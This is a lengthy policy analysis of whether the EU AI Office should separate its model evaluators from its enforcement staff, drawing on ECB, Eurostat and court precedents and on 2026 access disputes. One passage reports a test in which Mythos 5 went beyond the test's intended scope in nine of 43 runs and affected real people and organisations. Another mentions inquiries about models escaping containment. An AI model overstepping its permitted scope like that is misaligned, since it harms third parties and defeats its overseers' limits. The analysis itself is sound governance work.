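The mixed case teams in the July recruitment notices suggest that information passes between the units. The European Commission's web page about the Office also lists "evaluations to assess model capabilities" as part of investigating possible infringements. These descriptions do not show who can open which file, and a mixed team could in theory leave out anyone who had tested the model under investigation.

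The Office has also used informal contacts to decide on formal steps. It excluded some providers from the August safety questions because of earlier dialogue with them, so whoever chose the recipients must have known at least roughly what that dialogue had covered.

Constantin reported that gaps in the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered after the Hugging Face incident also led to formal requests. Neither episode involved the results of a model test, as far as is known. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's approach before August as "very cooperative". The three legal texts do not prevent the Office from using what it learned in that period.

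Senior officials deal with both the technical and the legal side of the work. On 6 May 2026 Sioli, the Office's director, told a committee of the European Parliament that the Office's analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model had found "significant capabilities", particularly in hacking. At the same hearing, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Sioli reminded the members that Anthropic would come under the Office's jurisdiction in August.

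Virkkunen's written answer to Parliament in June is less informative. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the conservative ECR group, had asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Pisonero Hernández reported that Virkkunen gave staff numbers and said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August. The reply did not mention a barrier, but this is weak evidence that none exists because Müller had not asked about one.

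### The 2026 talks on access to cyber-capable models

The Commission had a good opportunity to promise some form of separation in the spring of 2026, when it wanted access to models but could not yet demand it. In April, Anthropic described Mythos as too dangerous for public release because of its hacking abilities. By early May, the AI Office had held talks with the company but had not obtained access.

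Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that once the Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access if it needed it. This was closer to a warning than an assurance, and it gave no answer to any concern Anthropic had about how the Office would use its findings.

OpenAI was more forthcoming. On 7 May it began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). Four days later, Newman and Figueiredo reported in *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* (2026) that the company planned to offer the AI Office both this model and GPT-5.5.

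George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, said the aim was to make sure European institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure were "properly defended". TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* quotes a letter in which Osborne promised policymakers, institutions and businesses access to "defensive tools". Companies such as Deutsche Telekom and the bank BBVA already had GPT-5.5.

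OpenAI was therefore offering the model mainly as a tool for protecting networks. An official who used it to look for weaknesses in the Commission's systems would also learn how good it is at finding them. That knowledge could be relevant to whether OpenAI had properly assessed the model's risks. None of these accounts mentions a promise to keep such knowledge out of enforcement.

On 10 September, Regnier announced that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA had previously received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear whether the AI Office ever received the two models that OpenAI had planned to offer it in May.

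ENISA got access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported. The US government may have caused part of the delay. In June it made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to the model, then lifted the restriction, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). ENISA still had no access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched on 1 September.

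BDM wrongly describes ENISA's access as an examination under Article 55 of the AI Act. The power to demand access belongs to the Commission under Article 92. Regnier attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, which suggests that the company gave it voluntarily.

The choice of ENISA partly separated the testers from the people who could fine Anthropic. ENISA is a separate EU agency and cannot impose fines under the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so it would have to pass its findings to the AI Office before the Office could use them. But Virkkunen told Müller that ENISA also supports DG CONNECT, the department the Office belongs to. Regnier's announcement did not include the terms of access or any limit on what ENISA could pass on.

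If ENISA shared a worrying result, the Commission could use it to decide what to ask Anthropic or whether to order its own evaluation, but the result itself would not count as an Article 92 evaluation.

The closest thing to a published limit is in the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026). The plan announced a secure platform, due by the end of the year, where authorities and companies will be able to test AI for tasks such as finding and repairing software flaws. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, are to develop the platform.

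According to the plan, the platform is "not aimed to evaluate general-purpose AI models for compliance with the AI Act". This describes the tests' purpose but does not forbid the AI Office from using a result that happens to suggest an infringement. Participants will work under shared confidentiality rules, and ENISA will combine their results. Those rules could restrict how the results are used, but the plan does not mention such a restriction.

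The Commission also plans to support a separate European evaluation centre from 2027, which would test models for systemic risk. The centre is meant to help both the AI Office with its regulatory work and providers with compliance. Under the code of practice, providers must give the Office any available reports from outside evaluators. The centre's findings could therefore reach the Office even though the testers work elsewhere.

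A third document, the European Blueprint for structured access, could set clearer terms. It is also due by the end of 2026 and will give guidance on who should get access to cyber-capable models "and on which terms", according to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan*. Its planned contents include criteria for choosing recipients, security requirements and measures in case a company or foreign government withdraws access.

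The European Commission also wants the Blueprint to encourage organisations with access to the same model to share what they learn. The Commission's list of the Blueprint's contents does not include a limit on using these findings for enforcement. Unless the final text adds one, the Blueprint is more likely to increase the sharing of findings within the EU than to restrict it.

### The documents that would settle the question

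The lack of a published barrier does not prove that the Office has none. A director can decide who may open a folder without announcing it, and a company may have negotiated private terms for access to its model.

A general barrier between the two units is unlikely, however, because it would be hard to combine with the mixed case teams the Office is recruiting for. A narrower restriction is more plausible, such as letting only a few named evaluators handle a model's weights. This would help protect the weights from theft, but those evaluators could still tell case handlers what they had found.

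The best evidence of whether the Office has a barrier would be its internal instructions for evaluations and infringement cases, and the access settings of the systems that hold test results. These would show whether a case handler can open an evaluator's files and who must approve it. A rule that staff may see only what they "need to know" would not be enough, because a lawyer preparing a case against a provider could well need to know how its model performed. The instructions would have to exclude that lawyer explicitly and also cover conversations and job changes.

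The key documents for the voluntary tests are the agreements that gave ENISA access to the Anthropic and OpenAI models, and any arrangement for sharing ENISA's findings with the AI Office. The Commission's privacy notices might name the departments that receive personal data from an evaluation or investigation, but they may not cover test results that contain no personal data.

EU citizens and residents can request such documents under the EU's law on public access, Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would undermine an investigation or a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing them. The first formal request for access to a model under Article 92 may be an easier source of information, because its reasons may show whether the Commission intends to use the results to check compliance as well as to study the risk.

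## The argument for ring-fencing evaluators and the objections

A ring-fenced evaluation function is a team of testers who keep their files and findings apart from the officials who enforce the law. In the AI Office, it would put an information barrier around the people who test models. It would probably also need a referral threshold, meaning a level of seriousness above which the testers may or must pass a finding to case handlers. The argument for creating such a team has four premises:

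1. Evaluators need information that only a candid provider will give them.
2. Providers are less candid with a body that can fine them.
3. Separating evaluators from enforcers would restore that candour.
4. The gain in knowledge would outweigh the loss in enforcement.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to ring-fence evaluators within the Office. Some authors accept one of these premises, or something close to it, but argue for something else. The claim that separation would restore candour has the least evidence.

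### Why evaluators need candour

A provider knows things about its model that an outside tester may not discover in weeks of work. Its staff may know which instructions bring out a dangerous ability, or suspect that a safeguard fails in some languages. A candid provider volunteers this information, including unconfirmed suspicions.

Christoph calls the power to request information the foundation of the Office's enforcement, because the Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about what models can do and how companies trained them. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compares the Office with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and notes that some evaluations need very sensitive information or deep access to a model. Both texts support the view that evaluators depend on providers, but neither claims that providers must give the information voluntarily,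 and Christoph expects the Office to demand it.

The Office can demand a great deal of information from a company and fine it for a misleading answer. Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the Office without being asked.

However, the Office cannot demand a document that it does not know exists. Broad questions partly solve this problem. When the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic this autumn about every case in which a model had escaped containment, the question also covered incidents the Office had never heard of. But the Office must first think of the category, and it may not know what to ask if a model behaves in a way that nobody outside the company has seen.

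A company may also be able to refuse some questions. In competition cases, the Court of Justice has held since its 1989 *Orkem* judgment that the Commission cannot force a company to give answers that would admit an infringement. The same principle seems likely to apply under the AI Act. If it does, a provider could refuse to say whether it thinks its own safeguards were adequate, which an evaluator would want to know.

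The Office's powers are weakest before a model's release. The Act exempts research and testing at that stage, and Article 92 probably does not cover a model that a company offers only outside the EU. Findings are most useful before release, however, because the developer can still change the model before anyone uses it. The Office can legally demand much of what a candid provider would volunteer about a released model, but it depends largely on providers' goodwill for information about unreleased ones. It therefore does need candour, but in fewer cases than the premise implies.

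### How the power to fine affects candour

Providers have an obvious reason to be careful with the Office. If a company volunteers that one of its safety tests was badly designed, no rule stops the Commission from using the admission in a case against it. Thurnherr and colleagues list the Office's regulatory role and AISI's handling of companies' proprietary information among the differences to consider when the two bodies work together. They come close to the premise that companies are less open with the Office, but do not claim it.

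The power to fine also gives companies a reason to disclose bad test results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has a result that could prove a breach. If it volunteers the result, it expects a 30% chance of a EUR 100 million fine, an average cost of EUR 30 million. If it stays silent and the Office finds the result anyway, the fine rises to EUR 150 million because the company hid it. Silence is cheaper than disclosure if the chance of discovery is 10%, since it then costs EUR 15 million on average, but at 40% the average cost rises to EUR 60 million and disclosure is cheaper.

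The Office could therefore encourage companies to be candid either by ring-fencing its evaluators, which makes disclosure safer, or by having skilled testers work closely with case handlers, which makes the Office better at finding what companies hide.

Christoph offers some evidence that enforcement makes companies take their duties seriously. The Digital Services Act is the EU's law on online platforms. Within months of the date it began to apply to the largest platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X, and it later did the same against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph says that platforms that might have treated compliance as a formality changed their approach. A company can still answer every formal question on time without volunteering anything, and Christoph does not show that the platforms became more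 forthcoming.

The Commission also rewards cooperation in ways that don't depend on an information barrier. In its guidelines, it promises more trust to companies that sign the code of practice, while companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and must give more detail. Christoph suggests that the Office could make this difference visible to persuade more companies to sign.

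After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents that the Office found insufficient. The companies may have held something back because fines were close, but they may also have been in a hurry or misjudged what the Office wanted, so the episode does not settle the matter.

Access to Anthropic's models gives the premise somewhat better support. The AI Office had to seek access to Mythos for months. By contrast, Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described Mythos 5.1, released in September, as the first Anthropic model that AISI had not tested before release. This implies that AISI had tested the earlier models before their release.

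Fear of fines could explain the difference, since Anthropic knew that the Office would soon be able to impose them. But ENISA, which cannot fine model providers, also had to wait for Mythos 5. Anthropic may have worried that ENISA would pass its results to the Commission. The US restrictions in June also meant that the decision was not entirely Anthropic's.

### What the UK's experience shows

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK set it up in 2023 but, unlike the EU, chose not to regulate the development of the most advanced models (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). The UK has no law on AI models, so AISI does not need an internal rule to keep its findings from the enforcers of such a law, and companies that share a model with it do not have to trust one.

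AISI has had far more access than the AI Office. Thurnherr and colleagues report that by March 2025 AISI had evaluated 16 models, including one jointly with its American counterpart before release, while the Office had carried out no technical evaluations. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has since found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. AISI has also signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

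The UK AISI can get extensive access to models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left the model's internet connection on, as was AISI's standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

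AISI published these results on 4 August 2026. In October, Anthropic published its own investigation alongside an independent report. A tester that cannot impose fines can still embarrass a company, and in this case Anthropic continued to work with the findings publicly.

The same incident also gives a different reason for dividing the work. AISI had chosen to connect the model to the internet, so its set-up contributed to what went wrong. If a regulator had run the test and then considered a fine, it would have had to judge an incident it had helped to cause. Having a separate decision-maker consider the fine would resolve that conflict of interest without an information barrier.

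Less than a month after AISI's report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute a chance to test it. The reported explanation is political, though the timing might look like retaliation. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

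*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also concerned Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) had already described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from the two developers. Although the White House formally made a request, the export restrictions in June had given the companies good reason to treat it as more than that.

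The administration had reversed its position by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites an article in the Telegraph. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which also draws on the Telegraph, credits the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time since Politico's report. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic had released it on 1 September.

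AISI could not fine anyone in either August or September, so its lack of powers cannot explain why it lost or regained access. Its earlier good access may also have had several causes. AISI started early, recruited strong technical staff and built testing tools that other institutes now use, so developers got useful work from it for free. The UK is also a close American ally. The government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate the most advanced AI, which gave companies a reason to show that voluntary testing worked.

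AISI's record shows that a tester without enforcement powers can get deep access to models and publish what it finds, but not that companies cooperated because AISI could not punish them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that, without such powers, AISI relies on developers' goodwill and would need new legislation to compel them to cooperate.

The Commission might not have done better than AISI with Mythos 5.1. At launch, Anthropic made the model available only to a set of American organisations, so it was probably not on the EU market and Article 92 would not have applied. A ring-fenced team in Brussels would have been refused for the same reason as AISI.

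The closest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It tests models under voluntary agreements and cannot fine their developers. But the same department administers export controls on commercial technology, and the US government can stop a company from offering its model abroad, which can do more harm than many fines would. Developers work with CAISI anyway. This suggests that companies can tolerate a tester with a powerful government behind it, although they may feel they have little choice.

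Germany's planned AI security institute could become a closer comparison, because it would work with companies that are subject to the AI Act. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so the institute could not fine providers under those rules. If companies told the institute more than they told the AI Office, and knew what it passed on to Brussels, that would be better evidence for ring-fencing than the British case.

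### Whether an internal barrier would be enough

A company that trusts AISI might still distrust a ring-fenced team inside the AI Office. The team would belong to the Commission, which imposes the fines, can reorganise its units and enforces other digital laws against the same companies. The company would have to trust that staff would follow the ring-fencing rule during a dispute worth billions of euros, even though it could not see whether they did.

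The barrier also would not address companies' other reasons for withholding information. A company may worry that an official will leak a trade secret, that the testers will publish an embarrassing result, or that its own government will object. The White House's request to withhold models from AISI had nothing to do with European fines, and no arrangement between units of the Office would have changed it.

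Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that AISI and the AI Office work independently of each other on evaluations that need highly sensitive information or access, mainly to protect confidentiality. A company may well find this reassuring, since the British testers and the European regulator belong to different governments. It is much less clear that two units under one director could offer the same reassurance.

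A referral threshold that requires testers to report serious dangers to the enforcers will make companies most guarded about the most important findings. But if such reports are banned, the Office could learn that a model is dangerous and be unable to act. A threshold works better for minor matters, such as a near miss, a weak test or an early doubt about a safeguard, because companies could discuss these without fear of a fine. Several small reports might also reveal a larger problem.

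A complete barrier could even weaken the incentive to disclose. In the example of the hidden test result, the company had to consider that the Office might find it. If the evaluators found it but could not tell the case handlers, the company would have less reason to worry about hiding it. The barrier would make both disclosure and concealment safer, and the outcome would depend on how much the company wanted to help.

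These objections do not prove that a barrier would fail. A company may be more open with a named group of evaluators whose rules it can read, even if it never fully trusts the Commission. The Office could gather some evidence by comparing what providers volunteer under different terms. For example, it could promise not to base fines on the results of one series of tests. Until someone tries such a comparison, the claim that separation restores candour is a reasonable guess.

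### What enforcement would lose

Case handlers without technical colleagues are likely to bring weak cases. Suppose a provider responds to the preliminary findings by arguing that the Commission tested an outdated version of the model with unrealistic instructions. A lawyer cannot easily judge whether this is a serious flaw or an excuse. The evaluators who ran the test are best placed to answer, but a strict barrier would keep them out of the case.

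The Commission could give the enforcers their own technical staff or hire outside experts for each case, but both would be difficult. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The two units had less than half that number in the summer of 2026. Dividing the existing specialists would leave two small teams with some overlapping work.

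Technical staff are also hard to keep. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp and has worked with the EU and UK governments, told Axios (*Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*) that people on the British side had several times left for good jobs at OpenAI with two weeks' notice or less. This is one person's experience of the UK, but the AI Office also has trouble matching company pay, so a second technical team would be expensive and might not last.

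None of these authors argues that more candour would justify weaker enforcement, and two of the texts suggest that it would not. Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI in the UK, although the country already has AISI, so they evidently do not think testing without regulation is enough. Christoph accepts that the Office's collaborative first year served its purpose, but warns that the Office could lose credibility if it keeps relying on informal engagement.

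Neither text discusses a barrier with a referral threshold, which would have smaller drawbacks than a complete separation. How much smaller depends on what information the enforcers could still obtain themselves under each design.

### The separate case for independence

Evaluators may also need protection from politicians and companies. The AI Office promotes AI as well as supervising it, and its evaluators may find that a model European industry badly wants is dangerous. A government might press the Commission to ignore a test result for the sake of trade. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer might not want to offend it.

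These are reasons to give evaluators secure funding and control over their methods, and to set rules on their moves to industry. Case handlers are usually not the source of the pressure, so these reasons don't justify stopping evaluators from talking to them.

Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) note in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* that neither the Act nor the Decision founding the Office settles how much operational freedom it has. The Act requires national authorities to have adequate staff and money, but has no equivalent requirement for the Office.

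The paper compares three designs for EU supervision and favours the third: keeping the work inside the Commission, giving it to an agency at arm's length, or combining a Commission department with one or more such agencies. It also considers turning the Office into a service shared by the EU institutions, like CERT-EU, which handles their cybersecurity. It argues that this might weaken the Office as a regulator, because such services mainly provide support. This objection would matter less if only the testers moved, because they do not need to impose fines.

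The European Parliament considered a more independent Office in 2023, while negotiating the Act. Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the work on the law, proposed a body just short of a full EU agency, with its own legal personality, funding and staff. It would have been independent but accountable to Parliament and the Council, according to Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU's AI Rulebook*. Conservative members had previously resisted an AI agency because of its cost.

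The proposal would not have separated testers from enforcers. The new body would mainly have supported and coordinated national authorities, and in severe disagreements it would have decided which authority was responsible for a case. It could have been independent of the Commission and still shared all its information internally. The final Act instead placed the Office inside the Commission.

An information barrier can undermine evaluators' independence. If a senior official wanted to suppress an awkward finding, the evaluators would be better protected if they could send it directly to the enforcers, the scientific panel or the public. A strict barrier would prevent them from sending it to the enforcers, making it easier to suppress.

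## Whether a barrier could be built inside the Commission

A barrier between the AI Office's testers and case handlers would have precedents at two EU bodies, although neither fits closely. The European Central Bank (ECB) restricts what its bank supervisors and its monetary policy staff may pass to each other. Eurostat, the Commission's statistical department, may not give a company's survey answers to the rest of the Commission. The Commission also houses the technical staff of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency separately from the enforcers they work for.

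### The European Central Bank

The ECB sets interest rates for the euro area, and since November 2014 it has also supervised the area's largest banks. These tasks can conflict, because a supervisor worried about a weak bank might want low interest rates even when prices are rising.

Article 25 of Regulation 1024/2013, reprinted in the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision Volume 1*, requires the ECB's supervisory staff to be separate from its other staff and to have separate reporting lines. The ECB's Governing Council decides on both monetary policy and supervision, but must do so in separate meetings with separate agendas. The ECB must also publish its internal rules on exchanging information between the two functions.

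Decision ECB/2014/39 (EUR-Lex, 2014) contains those rules. Each side controls the confidential information it holds, and the other side must ask for it and show that it needs it for its own tasks. Who approves the request depends on the type of information.

| Information requested | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Reports that identify individual banks, and other raw data | The Executive Board, which runs the ECB |
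| Assessments and policy recommendations | The Executive Board, expressly |
| Anonymised bank reports held by the supervisors | The supervisors |
| Combined figures that reveal no individual bank and no pending policy | The side that holds them |

If the two sides disagree about access, the Executive Board decides. The side that receives information must analyse it independently and base its decisions on that analysis alone.

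In an emergency, each side must send the other any relevant information without delay, and the usual approval rules do not apply. The ECB reported that it activated this provision for a limited period in 2025 because of geopolitical tensions.

The European Court of Auditors examined the arrangement in 2016. It concluded that the ECB applied the principle of separation, but it found a gap in the "shared services", such as IT, human resources, legal advice and internal audit. These departments work for both sides, and the Decision exempts them from the approval rules. The ECB had not analysed the risks in each department, and most of them had no separate divisions for the two sides. The ECB also gave the auditors no evidence that it monitored whether staff respected the separation.

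Nika (2020), in *The ECB's Independence and the Principle of Separation*, also argues that the ECB has not fully achieved separation. Nika worries that one institution with both tasks will face conflicts of interest, especially when a monetary decision affects the health of important banks. Nika concludes that the EU would have to revise the ECB's powers, possibly by changing the treaties.

The ECB's rules show that an EU institution can run an information barrier with controlled exceptions. But the ECB's barrier serves a different purpose from the barrier proposed for the AI Office. The ECB's supervisory side inspects banks, demands documents from them and can fine them up to 10% of their annual turnover, so a bank that confides in its supervisor is giving information to people who may penalise it.

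The system of requests would also work less well for AI. Banks file standard reports, so monetary policy staff know what they can ask for. A case handler at the AI Office would not know that an evaluator had unexpectedly found a model writing malware, so could not request the result. The evaluators would need a duty or a right to refer such findings without being asked, and the ECB's rules provide for this only in emergencies.

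The ECB's procedure for penalty cases is closer to the AI Office's situation. Under Regulation 468/2014, supervisors who suspect certain breaches refer them to an independent investigating unit within the ECB. Its officers must not have supervised the bank concerned in the previous two years, but they can read the information the supervisors collected.

### Eurostat

Eurostat, like DG CONNECT, is a Commission department. It receives confidential data about companies and households, mostly through national statistical offices. Regulation 223/2009 on European statistics allows it to use these data only for statistical purposes, unless the company or person concerned has unambiguously agreed to another use.

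Article 22 of the Regulation also creates an information barrier inside the Commission. Only Eurostat's officials may see the data, and only within their specific area of work, though in exceptional cases Eurostat can give access to its other staff and its contractors. The restriction on use continues after they leave their jobs.

If a manufacturer reports its sales in a statistical survey, a Commission official calculating a competition fine for that manufacturer cannot get the figure from Eurostat and must ask the company. Published statistics can pass through the barrier, as long as nobody can identify the manufacturer from them. Researchers can also get controlled access to some confidential data for scientific purposes.

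Commission Decision 2012/504/EU sets out Eurostat's role within the Commission. Eurostat's director-general decides on statistical methods and the timing of releases, and may not take instructions on these from governments or other EU institutions. An outside board, the European Statistical Governance Advisory Board, reports every year on how Eurostat follows the European code of practice for statistics, which covers confidentiality. A similar board could help reassure AI companies, which would otherwise have no way to check a barrier inside the Office.

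Eurostat's arrangement is the existing one that best matches the argument that separation encourages candour, because people are more likely to answer a survey honestly if their answers cannot be used against them. However, Eurostat can do its job by publishing totals and averages, whereas an AI evaluation is about one company's model. Few companies make the most capable models, so even an anonymous statement that one of these models helps users build biological weapons could identify the company.

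Eurostat also rarely learns anything that calls for urgent action against the company that supplied the data. A strict limit on how sales figures are used therefore does the public little harm, but a similar limit could do great harm if it stopped the Commission from acting on a dangerous model.

Eurostat's other work shows that the Commission can also combine checking and enforcement. Eurostat verifies governments' deficit figures, and in 2015 the Council fined Spain EUR 18.93 million over unrecorded health spending in the Valencia region. Spain complained that many of the Commission's investigators were Eurostat staff who had already visited the country to check its figures. In *Spain v Council* (2017), the Court of Justice held that this did not in itself make the investigation biased.

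In that case the Council imposed the fine, whereas the Commission both tests AI models and fines their providers. Still, the judgment suggests that EU law does not require the Commission to keep evaluators out of its case teams.

### The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency

The Commission opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) in Seville in April 2023. ECAT is part of the Joint Research Centre, which has its own director-general. ECAT's technical staff study the algorithms that online platforms use to recommend posts, videos and products, and they help DG CONNECT enforce the Digital Services Act.

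The Digital Services Act allows the Commission to demand access to a platform's algorithms and an explanation of how they work. The Centre's staff help the enforcers understand what they receive. The Act contains no barrier between the Centre's staff and the case handlers in Brussels, so an engineer who finds that a video app steers teenagers towards content about self-harm can tell the case handlers.

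The Centre therefore separates managers and workplaces but allows information to pass. The Commission has housed scientists in another department to support enforcement, which is nearly the opposite of ring-fencing them. Novelli and colleagues note that the AI Office's founding Decision also provides for cooperation with the Centre.

The Commission could still house a ring-fenced team in the Joint Research Centre. If the AI Office's testers moved there, they would no longer share a director with the case handlers, and a different department would manage their budget and promotions. The Commission would also have to add a rule on sharing information, perhaps modelled on Eurostat's. The move would slow ordinary cooperation, because a lawyer with a question about a test would have to ask another department, possibly in another country.

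### One Commission with two sets of files

The Commission acts as a college, so its members take important decisions together and share responsibility for them. In *Commission v BASF* (1994), the Court of Justice held that the college itself must adopt both a decision to fine companies and the reasons for it. In *Commission v Germany* (1998), the Court added that commissioners must have access to the information on which they base a decision to act against a member state.

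A barrier probably wouldn't break this principle, though a provider might argue that it would because the commissioners would decide without some of what the Commission's staff know. The commissioners need only the information that supports the decision. If case handlers build a case entirely from documents they requested themselves, the commissioners can see its whole basis.

The barrier would be harder to apply to people near the top. Virkkunen is politically responsible for DG CONNECT and would normally be able to ask for any of its files. Departments must also consult the Commission's Legal Service on draft legal acts, so its lawyers might see both a decision requesting access to a model and a later draft decision imposing a fine. The Legal Service would need separate teams for the two, or the barrier would have the same gap that the auditors found at the ECB.

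The Commission also has a duty to examine all the relevant facts of a case carefully and impartially. The leading judgment, *Technische Universität München* (1991), concerned customs duty on an electron microscope. The Commission had relied on a group of experts, but there was no sign that its members had the technical knowledge to assess the instrument. The Court found the Commission's decision invalid.

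A provider could cite this judgment to challenge a fine if the case handlers had no qualified technical help, or if they had ignored a relevant test by the AI Safety unit. The Commission could reply that a published rule had prevented the case handlers from seeing the test. But the Act treats the whole Office as part of the Commission, and a court may not accept the Commission's own rule as an excuse for not knowing about the test.

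### Evidence that helps the provider

The most serious legal problem arises when the evaluators have evidence in the provider's favour. Suppose they test a model's safeguards 40 times and the safeguards hold 38 times. The case handlers, who cannot see these results, rely on the provider's internal documents to accuse it of having inadequate safeguards. The provider may not know about the 38 favourable results either, because the Commission can require it to switch off the logs that would record them.

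The provider's right of access to the file may not solve this, because the European Commission's Implementing Regulation does not define "file". If the file contains only what the case team has collected, the favourable results remain hidden. The Commission might also withhold the evaluators' report as an internal document.

Competition cases suggest this would be risky. In *Solvay* (1995), the General Court held that the Commission could not decide alone which documents would be useful to a company's defence. The Commission later fined Solvay again, but by then it had lost several binders from the file. In 2011 the Court of Justice annulled the new fines as well, because it could not rule out that the missing binders had contained evidence helpful to the company.

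The Commission can still open a sealed evaluation folder, so it could appoint someone outside both units to read it before sending preliminary findings. Competition cases already have a hearing officer, who is independent of the competition department and settles disputes about access to the file. The Implementing Regulation does not create such a post for AI cases.

Such an officer could give the provider any results that support its defence. The case handlers would see them too once the provider relied on them in its reply. Favourable results would then cross the barrier, but damaging ones would cross only if they met the referral threshold. Providers would probably welcome this, but the case handlers would be working with evidence selected to help the defence.

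Informal meetings would also need proper records. In 2022 the General Court annulled a EUR 997 million fine on the chipmaker Qualcomm, partly because the Commission had not properly recorded meetings and calls with other companies. If evaluators discuss a competitor's model with outside experts and keep no notes, nobody can later check whether they heard something that would help the model's provider.

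### The two purposes of an evaluation

A barrier makes little sense when the Office evaluates a model under Article 92 to check the provider's compliance, because the people who judge compliance need the result.

A barrier is easier to justify for an evaluation of systemic risk, but it cannot be complete. The Commission can demand mitigation only on the basis of such an evaluation, so someone outside the test team has to read the finding and draft the demand. If the Commission kept every finding within the test team, it could no longer use this power, which Parliament and the member states gave it.

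The European Commission may reopen a closed case under Article 6 of its Implementing Regulation if the systemic risks that the model poses change significantly. This is a further reason to share findings, because the evaluators would often be the first to notice such a change and the officials responsible for the closed case would need to hear about it.

The Office could decide the purpose of each evaluation in advance. The Implementing Regulation supports this by requiring the access the Commission requests to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. The Commission could state in its request that it was studying only systemic risk and that case handlers would not receive results below a certain level of seriousness.

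A barrier could force the Office to run the same test twice. If case handlers later needed to know how well the model resists misuse, which the evaluators had already measured, they would have to request access again for a compliance evaluation. The provider could object that the Act allows the Commission to request only strictly necessary data, and that the Commission already has the data. It would be awkward for the Commission to answer that one of its units refuses to share them with another.

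Voluntary tests avoid much of this difficulty. The Commission can make a demand under Article 93 without them, and it can agree with the provider beforehand on who will see the results. The duty to examine the facts and the provider's right to favourable evidence would still apply in a later case. But the provider would normally know about the test and could agree to release the results it wanted to rely on.

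### Which legal instrument a barrier would need

The simplest option is an internal working rule. Lucilla Sioli, the Office's director, could restrict access to evaluation folders, require approval for any exchange and keep evaluators off cases about models they had tested. The rule could take effect within days, but it would not bind Sioli's superiors, and a later director could cancel it just as quickly. Providers would also have little reason to rely on it, because it would be unpublished.

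Publishing the rule would make it stronger. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes guidelines on how it will act. It can depart from them only if it gives reasons compatible with principles such as equal treatment. A provider could rely on a published rule in court if the Commission broke it without giving such reasons.

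A formal Commission decision would suit a lasting barrier better. The Commission created the AI Office by decision and could amend that decision without asking Parliament or the Council. The amended decision could name the people on each side, set the referral threshold and let someone other than the shared director approve exceptions. It could also impose a waiting period on staff who change sides, as the ECB does for its investigators.

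The Commission could instead put the barrier in the Implementing Regulation. The Act lets the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations, and a rule on who receives the results would probably fall within that power. Any amendment would have to go through a committee of member state representatives, so the Commission could not change the barrier as easily as it could change a decision of its own. The rule would also sit beside the provisions on access to the file, where the drafters could deal with evidence that favours the provider.

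Neither instrument can override the Act. The Commission can choose whether to impose a fine and could promise not to base one on certain test results. But it could not remove the link between an evaluation and a demand for mitigation, or a provider's right to defend itself. A future Commission could also repeal the promise, although it would have difficulty applying the repeal to information a company had already handed over relying on the promise.

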